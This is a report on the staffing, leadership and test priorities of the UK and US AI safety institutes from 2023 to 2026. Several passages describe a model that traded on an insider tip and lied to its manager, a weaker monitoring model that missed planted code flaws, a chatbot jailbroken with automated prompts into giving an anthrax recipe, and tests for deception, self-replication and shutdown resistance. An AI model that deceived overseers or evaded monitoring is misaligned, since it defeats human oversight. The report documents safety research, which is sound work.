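# Leadership appointments and staff backgrounds at the UK and US AI safety institutes

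## The two institutes and the ways a test priority can be set

The UK and the US each have a small government institute that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for abilities that could cause serious harm. Both date from 2023. Neither can block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. The institutes have hired from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and the security services, which raises the question of how far these staff decided what to test. Ministers, AI companies and outside contractors also influence that choice, and separating their influence from the staff's takes some care.

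### Names, parents and budgets

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, set up that June and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security and crime. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. In 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year.

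The US Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction and partly to carry out his executive order on AI. It placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement science and standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, read the new name as a sign that the administration embraced AI development. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth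 of the UK institute's. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in.

Testing at both institutes depends largely on the consent of the companies that build the most capable models. DSIT wrote at the outset that the UK institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would depend on access the companies had pledged to the prime minister. The US body works through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards.

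### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. In one of its first evaluations, the UK institute tested language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over those two years (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Such a test takes little effort, and staff can rerun it on next year's model. But it cannot show whether someone with bad intentions would get further in a laboratory with the model's help than without it. The institute described question sets as potentially "broad but shallow" and useful mainly for showing where a more intensive test is worthwhile.

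An uplift study compares how well people do a task with a model and with existing tools such as web search. The institute's early findings were mixed. Models often supplied about the same information as web search. In some cases a model could coach the user and troubleshoot, which search could not do, but models were also wrong often enough that they might hinder a novice.

In safeguard testing, staff attack the protections that a developer has built into a model. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the UK institute's experts asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. In agent evaluations, the model gets tools and a goal instead of a question. In one of the institute's agent evaluations, the model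 attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours.

Each kind of test needs its own specialists, who have to repeat the work as new models appear. In February 2024 the UK institute had two dozen researchers and conceded that it could not evaluate every released model. It chose models by rough signs of danger, such as the computing power used to train them and how accessible they were likely to be.

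The institute also had to choose among risks. The founding paper had named four areas for early tests: capabilities that malicious actors could exploit, effects on society, the strength of safeguards and security, and loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. The first covered cybercrime, chemistry and biology, persuasion, disinformation and the acquisition of weapons. Three months later, the institute's work on misuse had narrowed to cyberattack and chemical and biological capabilities. The institute said it concentrated on significant and plausible risks for which it had in-house capability or a capable partner. The agenda therefore depended partly on people's expertise, and a grave risk could go untested because nobody on staff or on contract knew how to test it.

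### The recruiting pools

The two institutes have drawn on people from six main professional backgrounds, and people from each background tend to have learned to ask a particular kind of question. This is a generalisation, and many have more than one of these backgrounds.

In 2023, AI developers had most of the practical experience of evaluating advanced systems. DSIT noted that most evaluations of the most advanced systems were taking place inside the top companies, where no outsider could verify the results. Someone who has worked at an AI developer is used to assessing, by a deadline, whether a model is fit to release, given what it can do and how well its safeguards hold.

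University researchers are more likely to ask whether a finding would hold up under a proper comparison. An early cyber study shows why that matters. The security firm Trail of Bits, working with the UK institute, broke a cyberattack into discrete tasks and scored language models on each against expert performance. Nobody measured how people did without a model, so the study could offer an expert judgment that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, but it could not show how much they would help.

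Some nonprofits work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and study what a model might do of its own accord. One of them, Apollo Research, built a toy stock-trading environment, which the institute presented at the Bletchley summit. A model managed a portfolio for a fictional company, received messages that the company might go bankrupt, and then got an insider tip that it knew it could not legally use. It traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied when its manager asked about the trade. Someone from a security agency would be less likely to design that test, because the wrongdoing comes from the model alone, with no enemy involved.

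Security agencies start by asking who would attack, how, and what AI would add. They also hold secret knowledge, which is why DSIT argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The US institute gets much of this expertise from other parts of government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group of experts from bodies including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

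Career civil servants naturally ask what decision a result will inform and who has the authority to make it. The UK's AI Security Institute wants some of that habit in all its recruits. On its careers page, it asks for people who track what influences decisions and drop work that doesn't.

NIST's measurement scientists are concerned with whether two laboratories running the same test would get the same answer. When the US institute enlarged its leadership in April 2024, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, welcomed the newcomers as people who would help establish "the measurement science" of safe AI (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The same concern appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which gives the public three months to comment on a draft guide to uplift evaluations.

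Hiring rules and pay affect the mix of staff. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but civil service nationality requirements apply to other posts, and some jobs need security vetting that usually requires years of UK residence. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reported that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. People who give up that much money to work on a subject probably care a good deal about which part of it they work on.

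### How a risk becomes a priority

A testing priority is a risk that an institute gives staff, money and test time ahead of other risks. An institute can set its priorities in at least five ways, one of which is to follow the interests of its staff.

Of the ways a test priority can be set, a political mandate is the easiest to trace. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed the renamed US center to focus on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It also directed the center to look for back doors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. These instructions explain why the center then worked on those subjects, without any need to infer the reason from its staff list. The mandate is also easy to change because, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed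 out in July 2026, no statute sets out the center's responsibilities.

Ministers can signal their priorities without rewriting a remit, most obviously through funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the UK institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The same security package included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes, which would have made ministers' concerns clear to the institute's managers. The American evidence is thinner because it rests on unnamed officials, and changes in reporting lines are only indirect evidence of changes in tests. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, says Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center from about April 2026.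 Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials were more recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The institutes also influence ministers. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a committee of MPs from a letter that the UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had just sent him. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) printed the exchange. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that it was highly uncertain whether AI could one day do this without any human involvement. If ministers now ask for more work on that risk, they will be acting partly on the institute's own advice.

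The access that developers grant limits what the institutes can test, whatever ministers or staff want. The UK institute's researchers are not told how the top models are trained, so they can study what a finished model does but cannot easily tell what in its training caused that behaviour. Access can also lead an institute to focus on a particular subject. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model named Mythos for fear of its hacking ability, and the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive it for safety testing. The institute's findings came out six days after the announcement. In the US, the terms of access have changed to follow the center's mandate. Axios reported that the center had renegotiated its 2024 agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

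The tests that contractors already have can also set priorities, because a new institute with a summit a few months away will use what exists. For its session on loss of control at Bletchley, the UK institute turned to METR, a nonprofit that had already published a report on AI agents. In one of METR's examples, an agent researched a student and drafted a convincing phishing email but failed to set up an account to send it from. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, supplied an experiment in which a weaker model checked a stronger model's code and missed planted flaws about half the time. Including Apollo, which supplied the trading demonstration, the existing interests of three outside groups helped decide what policymakers saw.

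Staff interests are the hardest cause of a test priority to document because no one records them. But the UK institute advertises the freedom to pursue "research bets" without product pressure, which shows that its managers leave some room for those interests.

### Four checks on whether a hire mattered

A new test can have many causes, so a new arrival in the same year is only weak evidence that the person prompted it. Four checks help to establish whether they did, and these apply equally to the first recruits of 2023 and the directors of late 2026.

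If an appointment changed an institute's test priorities, the change should have come after the person arrived. For the UK, the baseline is the founding paper of November 2023, which already included cyberattack, biology, safeguards, social harms and loss of control. Nobody who joined later can have added these to the list, though a later arrival may have moved staff and money between them. Timing can also mislead, because an institute that has already decided to work on a risk will hire someone who understands it, and the appointment is then a result of the priority.

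If someone published a test design or a form of safety argument before joining an institute, and the institute then adopted it, that is good evidence that the person influenced how the institute tests, but not what it chooses to test. For example, a recruit from a developer might bring a better way of attacking safeguards to a team that would have tested safeguards anyway.

An institute's test priorities might have changed even with the same leaders and staff. The two institutes can serve as rough controls for each other. Both have given high priority to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, under different governments and with different staff, which suggests that these priorities largely reflect concerns any state would have. Progress in the models also matters, because once a model can carry out a long attack on a corporate network, even an institute whose staff have no particular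 interest in cybersecurity has reason to investigate.

Another check is whether a line of work continues after the person who championed it leaves. Turnover has made this check practical. Jade Leung, for example, stepped back as the UK institute's chief technology officer at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If the work stops, it probably depended on that person. If it continues, either the person built something durable or the work never depended on them, and only the search for other causes can show which.

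All four checks depend on what the institutes disclose. The UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to keep people from manipulating its tests, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. The US center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform by August 2026, when Congress began asking why. Outsiders can therefore learn which risks an institute has announced much more easily than how many people work on each. A new item on a published list is weaker evidence than a shift in staff would be.

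## The UK Taskforce's first recruits in 2023

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a Cambridge PhD to advise the technology secretary. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, he had earlier been an AI researcher at Mila, an institute in Montreal, and a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco. Hogarth's background was in business. He had founded the music start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on AI progress since 2018.

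Hogarth had also voiced his worries publicly. In April 2023, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), he argued in the Financial Times that a corporate race toward "God-like" AI could, at worst, destroy the human race. The government announced his appointment two months later. According to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the Taskforce had an initial £100 million, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. He also had the kind of delegated authority that the Vaccine Taskforce had used during the pandemic, which let him make decisions quickly.

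### Counting years of experience

Hogarth judged his progress by one number, the combined years of frontier AI experience in his research team. It started at three, all Rajkumar's. The Taskforce gave the total as more than 50 in its first progress report on 7 September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) and 150 in its second on 30 October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). By January 2024 it was 168, and Hogarth (2024) called it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator) in *AI Safety Institute*.

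The number goes up with each new researcher and with the length of each researcher's career. Senior hires raise it more, since someone with 15 years in the field counts for as much as five people with three years each. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), from a hearing on 12 September, Hogarth said he had ten people with real frontier expertise, or about five years each. By February 2024 he had 23 technical researchers, with an average of about seven years. Experience mattered because, as Hogarth told the committee, assessing how much a model would help a hacker requires staff who can fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task) and who understand how to extend what it can do.

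The figure for frontier experience omits other relevant expertise. A microbiologist or a GCHQ hacker who had never worked on AI would not have increased it, although either might recognise a dangerous answer sooner than a machine learning researcher would. None of the three progress reports defined a year of frontier experience, so a year spent studying how models deceive people presumably counted the same as a year spent making models faster.

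Civil servants also added nothing to the total. Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Nate Burnikell, its Head of Safety, had worked on the pandemic and on the scheme that found homes in Britain for displaced Ukrainians. According to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*, he went on to set the institute's research strategy and lead its technical research and evaluation teams, and then became its chief strategy officer. Hogarth's metric therefore does not measure his influence on the tests.

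The figure of 168 is also a poor guide to whether people stay. Hogarth announced in the same report that two of his best-known recruits, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, were stepping back.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had worked with the government on AI for seven years, told the Lords committee that talk of a lack of expertise left him "a little annoyed". He pointed to the AI Council, on which he had served, the Alan Turing Institute and a new £30 million hub for responsible AI. Hogarth's count began at one because it covered only full-time employees of a single department. The gap was real, since an advisory council does not test new models, but the count understated the British state's expertise in AI.

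### Hiring at a tenth of the pay

Yarin Gal, who heads a machine learning group at Oxford, became the Taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor. Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge whose group works on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme in the months before the Bletchley summit. Other researchers had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The last three belong to the alignment community, the network of researchers and funders concerned chiefly with catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. The progress reports don't give numbers for each employer, so it is unclear whether this community supplied most of the team or only a few members. In late October the Taskforce added Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Chowdhury, a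 specialist in social harms.

All of the recruits were expensive to hire. Hogarth told the Lords that the researchers he wanted were getting offers of ten times as much to stay in the private sector, and TIME put the top salaries at several million dollars a year. Companies could also offer prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions obstacles within the civil service, including rigid promotion structures, slow security clearance and name-blind recruitment, which can make it harder to spot people with a rare technical skill.

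Hogarth gave differing accounts of how hard it was to recruit researchers. In September he told TIME that neither budget nor competition from technology companies had been a barrier, because a "community of researchers" had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. In the October progress report, he said his hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Both statements could be true if low pay put off most researchers but not those who already worried about where AI was heading.

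Hogarth wrote of the Taskforce's recruitment, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted a job advert for engineers who cared deeply about the "long-term implications of their work". In *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a person with no connection to the Taskforce shared Hogarth's first public call for recruits on the Effective Altruism Forum, and said he seemed to take existential risk from AI seriously. The forum is a website for followers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many of them regard extinction through AI as a serious possibility.

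Low pay favours recruits who care strongly about the subject, and in 2023 many researchers who cared strongly about AI safety belonged to the alignment community. That community could therefore have ended up over-represented without anyone planning it. This is an inference from how the Taskforce recruited, and none of the recruits' reasons for joining are on record.

### The advisory board and the partners

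The first advisory board had seven members. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an investor and the prime minister's joint representative for the summit.

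Hogarth told the Lords committee that he had put these people together because AI companies had been working out the national security implications of their products by themselves, with no link to the people in government who had spent their careers on cyber and biological attacks. Baroness Harding, a committee member, objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and pointed out that Mary Warnock, whose report prepared the way for Britain's law on embryo research, had been a philosopher. She also thought the staff sounded like a single-discipline team. Hogarth answered that the Taskforce was 11 weeks old, that more board members would follow, and that Stokes-Lampard could speak for front-line doctors whose patients had used ChatGPT to diagnose themselves.

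The board's membership indicates whom Hogarth could consult, but it is weak evidence of who influenced the tests, because the progress reports do not record what the board advised.

The outside partners are more informative, because the Taskforce mostly gave its reason for choosing each one.

| Partner | Date | Risk or task |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (later METR) | September 2023 | AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help |
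| Redwood Research, RAND | September 2023 | Risks just beyond the current frontier, alongside ARC Evals |
| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | Cyberattack |
| Collective Intelligence Project | September 2023 | Harms to society |
| Center for AI Safety | September 2023 | Links with the wider scientific community |
| Apollo Research | October 2023 | Deceptive behaviour and loss of human control |
| OpenMined | October 2023 | Infrastructure for safety research across governments and outside organisations |

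The AI companies Advai and Faculty and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific brought the number of partners to 11. Some partners provided staff as well as tests. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's coding model Codex. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, joined the Taskforce on secondment. Four of the 11 partners (ARC Evals, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo) belonged to the alignment community, and only one worked mainly on social harms.

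### Who chose the summit's subjects

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, 1 November 2023, the Taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

The list fits the team's backgrounds fairly well. The security officials on the board, Trail of Bits and Gryphon Scientific all had expertise in misuse. Krueger, Christiano and the four alignment organisations all worked on problems related to loss of control. Fewer people worked on societal harm, chiefly Chowdhury and the Collective Intelligence Project. Nobody specialised in unpredictable progress, but Hogarth had stressed it, telling the Lords that the computing power available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. From the staff list and the summit programme alone, one might conclude that the recruits had chosen the subjects.

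Extreme risk was on Rishi Sunak's agenda before Hogarth had hired anyone. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he surprised them by asking about a declaration they had signed, which compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also got them to agree to let the government test their models before release. About three weeks later, he spoke of "the most extreme risks of all" in a speech in London. The government announced Hogarth's appointment days after that.

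The government also decided the subject of the summit separately. Its official introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit*, named misuse and loss of control as the two areas of focus and described the abilities of future models as very hard to predict. These three subjects account for three of the four demonstrations. The government's discussion paper for the summit had sections on misuse, loss of control and societal harms, and *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four discussion topics at Bletchley that closely match the Taskforce's four.

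Societal harm is the exception. The official introduction left misinformation, bias and job losses to other international processes and to each country's own policy. Yet the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, listed the summit's focus as misuse, loss of control and societal harms, and the Taskforce included societal harm in its demonstrations. The government may have been responding to critics such as Harding. The Collective Intelligence Project, a partner since September, may also have pressed for the subject's inclusion. Chowdhury is a less likely cause, because the Taskforce announced her recruitment and the four subjects in the same report, two days before the summit.

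The security agencies' influence on the choice of subjects is less clear. Hogarth told the Lords that people were giving briefings about potentially serious increases in certain national security risks, but he did not say who. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary, Donelan (2023), repeated DSIT's argument that only governments could test for such risks, and added that a private company could face legal consequences for running the tests. Lawrence asked why, if security was the subject, the Ministry of Defence was not doing the work, as the Pentagon was in the US. The agencies' concerns would explain the attention to cyberattack and biological weapons, but much less of the interest in loss of control, which need not involve an attacker.

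This explanation doesn't account for where Sunak's agenda came from. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* describes Rajkumar as a leading figure behind the summit, and Clifford helped design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023. The declaration that Sunak asked about came from the Center for AI Safety, which became a Taskforce partner that September. Bengio and Christiano reviewed the summit's discussion paper, but the UK government's *Frontier AI* shows that Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI catastrophe, did too. The alignment community therefore probably influenced what the government worried about, but most of that influence came through public argument and advice to ministers, before the Taskforce hired its researchers.

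Hogarth's own influence is clearest in what the Taskforce left for later. Its original mission included finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities. "We have chosen to prioritise the national security risks up front," he told the Lords, calling this a matter of sequencing. In November DSIT took the other two parts of the mission back as policy work and left the new institute with safety alone. But the government had also pushed for this priority, since the notice of his appointment had already made safety research a key focus in the run-up to the summit.

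The recruits and partners had more say over testing methods than over what to test. Apollo, which had studied strategic deception since its founding, tested a model as a simulated stock trader, though the prime minister's mandate did not require this. The test became the summit's best-known example of loss of control. Members of the Taskforce presented it, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) explains that the company wanted evaluations that would reveal when a model became able to deceive its overseers, because such a model might also cheat on safety tests.

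Krueger may have helped choose Apollo's test, since planning the programme was his job, but no public document records what he recommended. He returned to academia and to advocacy on AI safety after about six months. The institute's test areas in February 2024 still included AI systems that might replicate themselves, deceive people or build more powerful models, so its interest in loss of control evidently did not depend on him.

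### Hogarth's investments and the 2023 criticism

Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies, some of which his new staff might have to test. When he took the job, he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, reviewed all his investments. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which DSIT had judged out of scope but which became a Taskforce partner that autumn.

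DSIT priced the shares as of June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, rather than the date of sale. The sales were still incomplete when he appeared before the Lords in September, and without that rule he could have profited from a rise in Anthropic's value while running the body that would test its models. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to share what he learned in government with his outside businesses. He continued to work at Plural, but took no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the Taskforce's scope. The role was unpaid, and he told the committee that selling the shares had been "reasonably expensive". Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, urged him to make the arrangements public for his own protection, and he agreed.

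The press was more concerned with the team's beliefs. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the campaigning journalism group The Citizens, appeared two days before the summit. It argued that the Taskforce was neglecting the harms AI was already causing in favour of speculative ones, and that this benefited large technology companies by drawing attention away from their own conduct and helping them keep out competitors. It also described the team's personal and financial ties to effective altruism. It reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the movement and had helped Mila, the institute of his former supervisor Bengio, obtain a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders. It also reported that Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million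 to OpenAI, where he then worked. It referred readers to a Politico story for further concerns about Christiano's Alignment Research Center and the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak.

Byline Times also described ties unrelated to effective altruism. Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had taken money from two founders of DeepMind, and Mila had received millions of dollars from Google. DSIT did not respond to the publication's questions.

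Several people around the Taskforce shared funders and concerns, but Byline Times did not identify a test that the Taskforce ran, or failed to run, because of these ties. Its argument is strongest on how the Taskforce balanced its work, because in September 2023 one partner organisation worked on social harms and no one on the advisory board specialised in them.

Although Hogarth's essay had warned about superintelligent AI, he had already told TIME in September that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first, and gave cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens as examples. People interested only in extinction would be unlikely to choose those priorities, and the security officials on his board would have chosen them too. But his answer did not cover loss of control, which the government had made one of the summit's two main subjects. *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper the government prepared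 for the summit, found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, and added that many experts considered one highly unlikely.

The Lords committee sided partly with the critics in February 2024. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) summarised the committee's findings that British policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and that there was a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials meant to oversee it. The government replied in May that everyone who joined the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts of interest, Computer Weekly reported. That requirement covers shares and outside jobs but doesn't address the complaint about narrowness, because a researcher who owns no shares can still be convinced that one risk matters far more than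 the others.

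## Jade Leung and the test methods that came from AI developers

Jade Leung joined the Taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023 and went on to lead the UK institute's technical work and advise two prime ministers. She is the obvious case to examine when asking whether former employees of AI companies brought the companies' ideas about risk into government. However, she had worked on AI governance at Oxford before OpenAI hired her, and several of the institute's test methods did not originate with AI companies.

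### From Oxford to OpenAI to Whitehall

According to BusinessCloud, Leung was head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) from 2017 to 2020. GovAI's *Jade Leung* describes her as a co-founder of the centre, which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. She finished an Oxford doctorate in AI governance in 2019. An OECD biography, *Jade Leung*, adds that she advised start-ups "which aim to improve the long-term future". Longtermists, who hold that the long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions, often use similar language, but the phrase is weak evidence of Leung's own beliefs.

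Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. She led the governance team, which worked on safety standards, international cooperation and the regulation of the most advanced systems, according to The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*. This was policy work, but it brought her close to dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. In February 2023 she co-organised a one-day workshop on these evaluations. She also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which thanks the workshop participants for their insights.

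Perrigo, who profiled Leung for TIME in 2024, wrote that she took a big pay cut to join the institute. Leung argued that a public body outside the companies that develop AI should decide how to govern it. Her main job, besides recruiting staff, was to design and oversee tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The institute was also developing a set of tests, which Perrigo called "more speculative", of whether AI systems could escape their designers' control.

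The *Fourth progress report* from the institute (AISI) lists Leung's appointment as chief technology officer among the events of February to May 2024, although Perrigo's profile and Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, give the impression that she held the post from the start. The institute had therefore published its list of test areas, in early February, before she formally took charge of technical work. She had been on the staff for about four months by then and may well have helped to write it.

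In August 2025 Keir Starmer made Leung his AI adviser, replacing Matt Clifford. Under the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and split her time between Number 10 and the institute. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons, and became the institute's vice-chair, security adviser to the government's current AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office credited her with helping to build the institute's research capability and programme of work, but did not name a test she had introduced. In February 2024 Hogarth had also praised her in general terms, calling her a pioneer of "safety protocols".

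### The extreme-risks paper and the institute's list

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, is the best record of the ideas about testing that Leung had endorsed as a co-author before she entered government. Of its 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic, and the other eight at universities and nonprofits, including two at GovAI.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for harm on a scale that very few existing evaluations addressed, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They separated what a model can do (its dangerous capabilities) from what it tends to do, which they proposed to measure with "alignment evaluations". As a rule of thumb, they suggested that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused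 or misaligned. This rule makes capability tests useful even when nobody can predict who will use a model or how it will behave. Much of the paper is about who should see the results and how they should affect decisions to continue training a model, release it or guard it more closely. Those questions were closer to Leung's field than test design was.

The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. The institute's February 2024 list had four headings: misuse (chemical and biological capabilities, and cyber offence), societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards.

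| Dangerous capability in the 2023 paper | On the institute's February 2024 list? |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes, under misuse |
| Weapons acquisition | Partly: chemical and biological capabilities only |
| Self-proliferation | Yes, as the ability to replicate autonomously |
| Deception | Yes, under autonomous systems |
| AI development | Yes, as the ability to create more powerful models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Not by name, though societal impacts included the effects of interacting with AI |
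| Political strategy | No |
| Long-horizon planning | No |
| Situational awareness, such as knowing when a test is under way | No |

All three of the institute's examples under autonomous systems appear in the paper. Cyberattacks and biological weapons would be on almost any government's list, but in 2023 few governments would have thought of AI systems that copy themselves. The overlap under this heading is therefore the best evidence that the paper, or people who shared its ideas, influenced the institute.

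The paper also covers safeguards, but as part of alignment evaluation, which includes checking whether a model resists malicious users who try to reach its dangerous capabilities. The paper and the institute's list differ on societal impacts. Shevlane and colleagues left out what they called structural risks, which depend heavily on social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. They also left out harm from models that do important tasks incompetently, because they considered existing kinds of evaluation most relevant to it. The institute's list has no heading for incompetence either.

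The institute's list left out most of the paper's alignment evaluations, which would test whether models pursue their own long-term goals, seek power, resist being shut down or collude with other AI systems. Shevlane and colleagues expected such tests to be the hardest to build, because a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. That difficulty may be why the institute began with capabilities.

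The institute probably drew on the paper for its list, but it could have done so without hiring Leung. The paper was public before the Taskforce had a chair, and three of its other authors had roles at the Taskforce by September 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano on its advisory board, and Divya Siddarth on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project. Leung arrived after them, only days before the institute's founding paper set out what it would test.

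### How the methods work and how they arrived

A test method can reach an institute through a new employee, a contractor or a published paper, and only the first of these depends on whom the institute hires.

The use of expert question sets came mainly from published research. Shevlane and colleagues noted that AI researchers were already using standard tests to measure bias, truthfulness and other properties of models. For a dangerous subject, specialists write the questions and people with relevant doctorates answer them to set a baseline. The model is then given the questions, and in the institute's recent sets other language models grade the answers. For its first published results, AISI (2024) tested five models in April 2024 on more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions, which it kept private. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested withholding some tests because a model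 can score well without having the ability in question if the test was in its training data.

The later sets have more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in early 2024. Writing such questions requires expertise in chemistry and biology more than experience at AI companies, and the institute could get that expertise from partners, of which it had more than 20 by February 2024.

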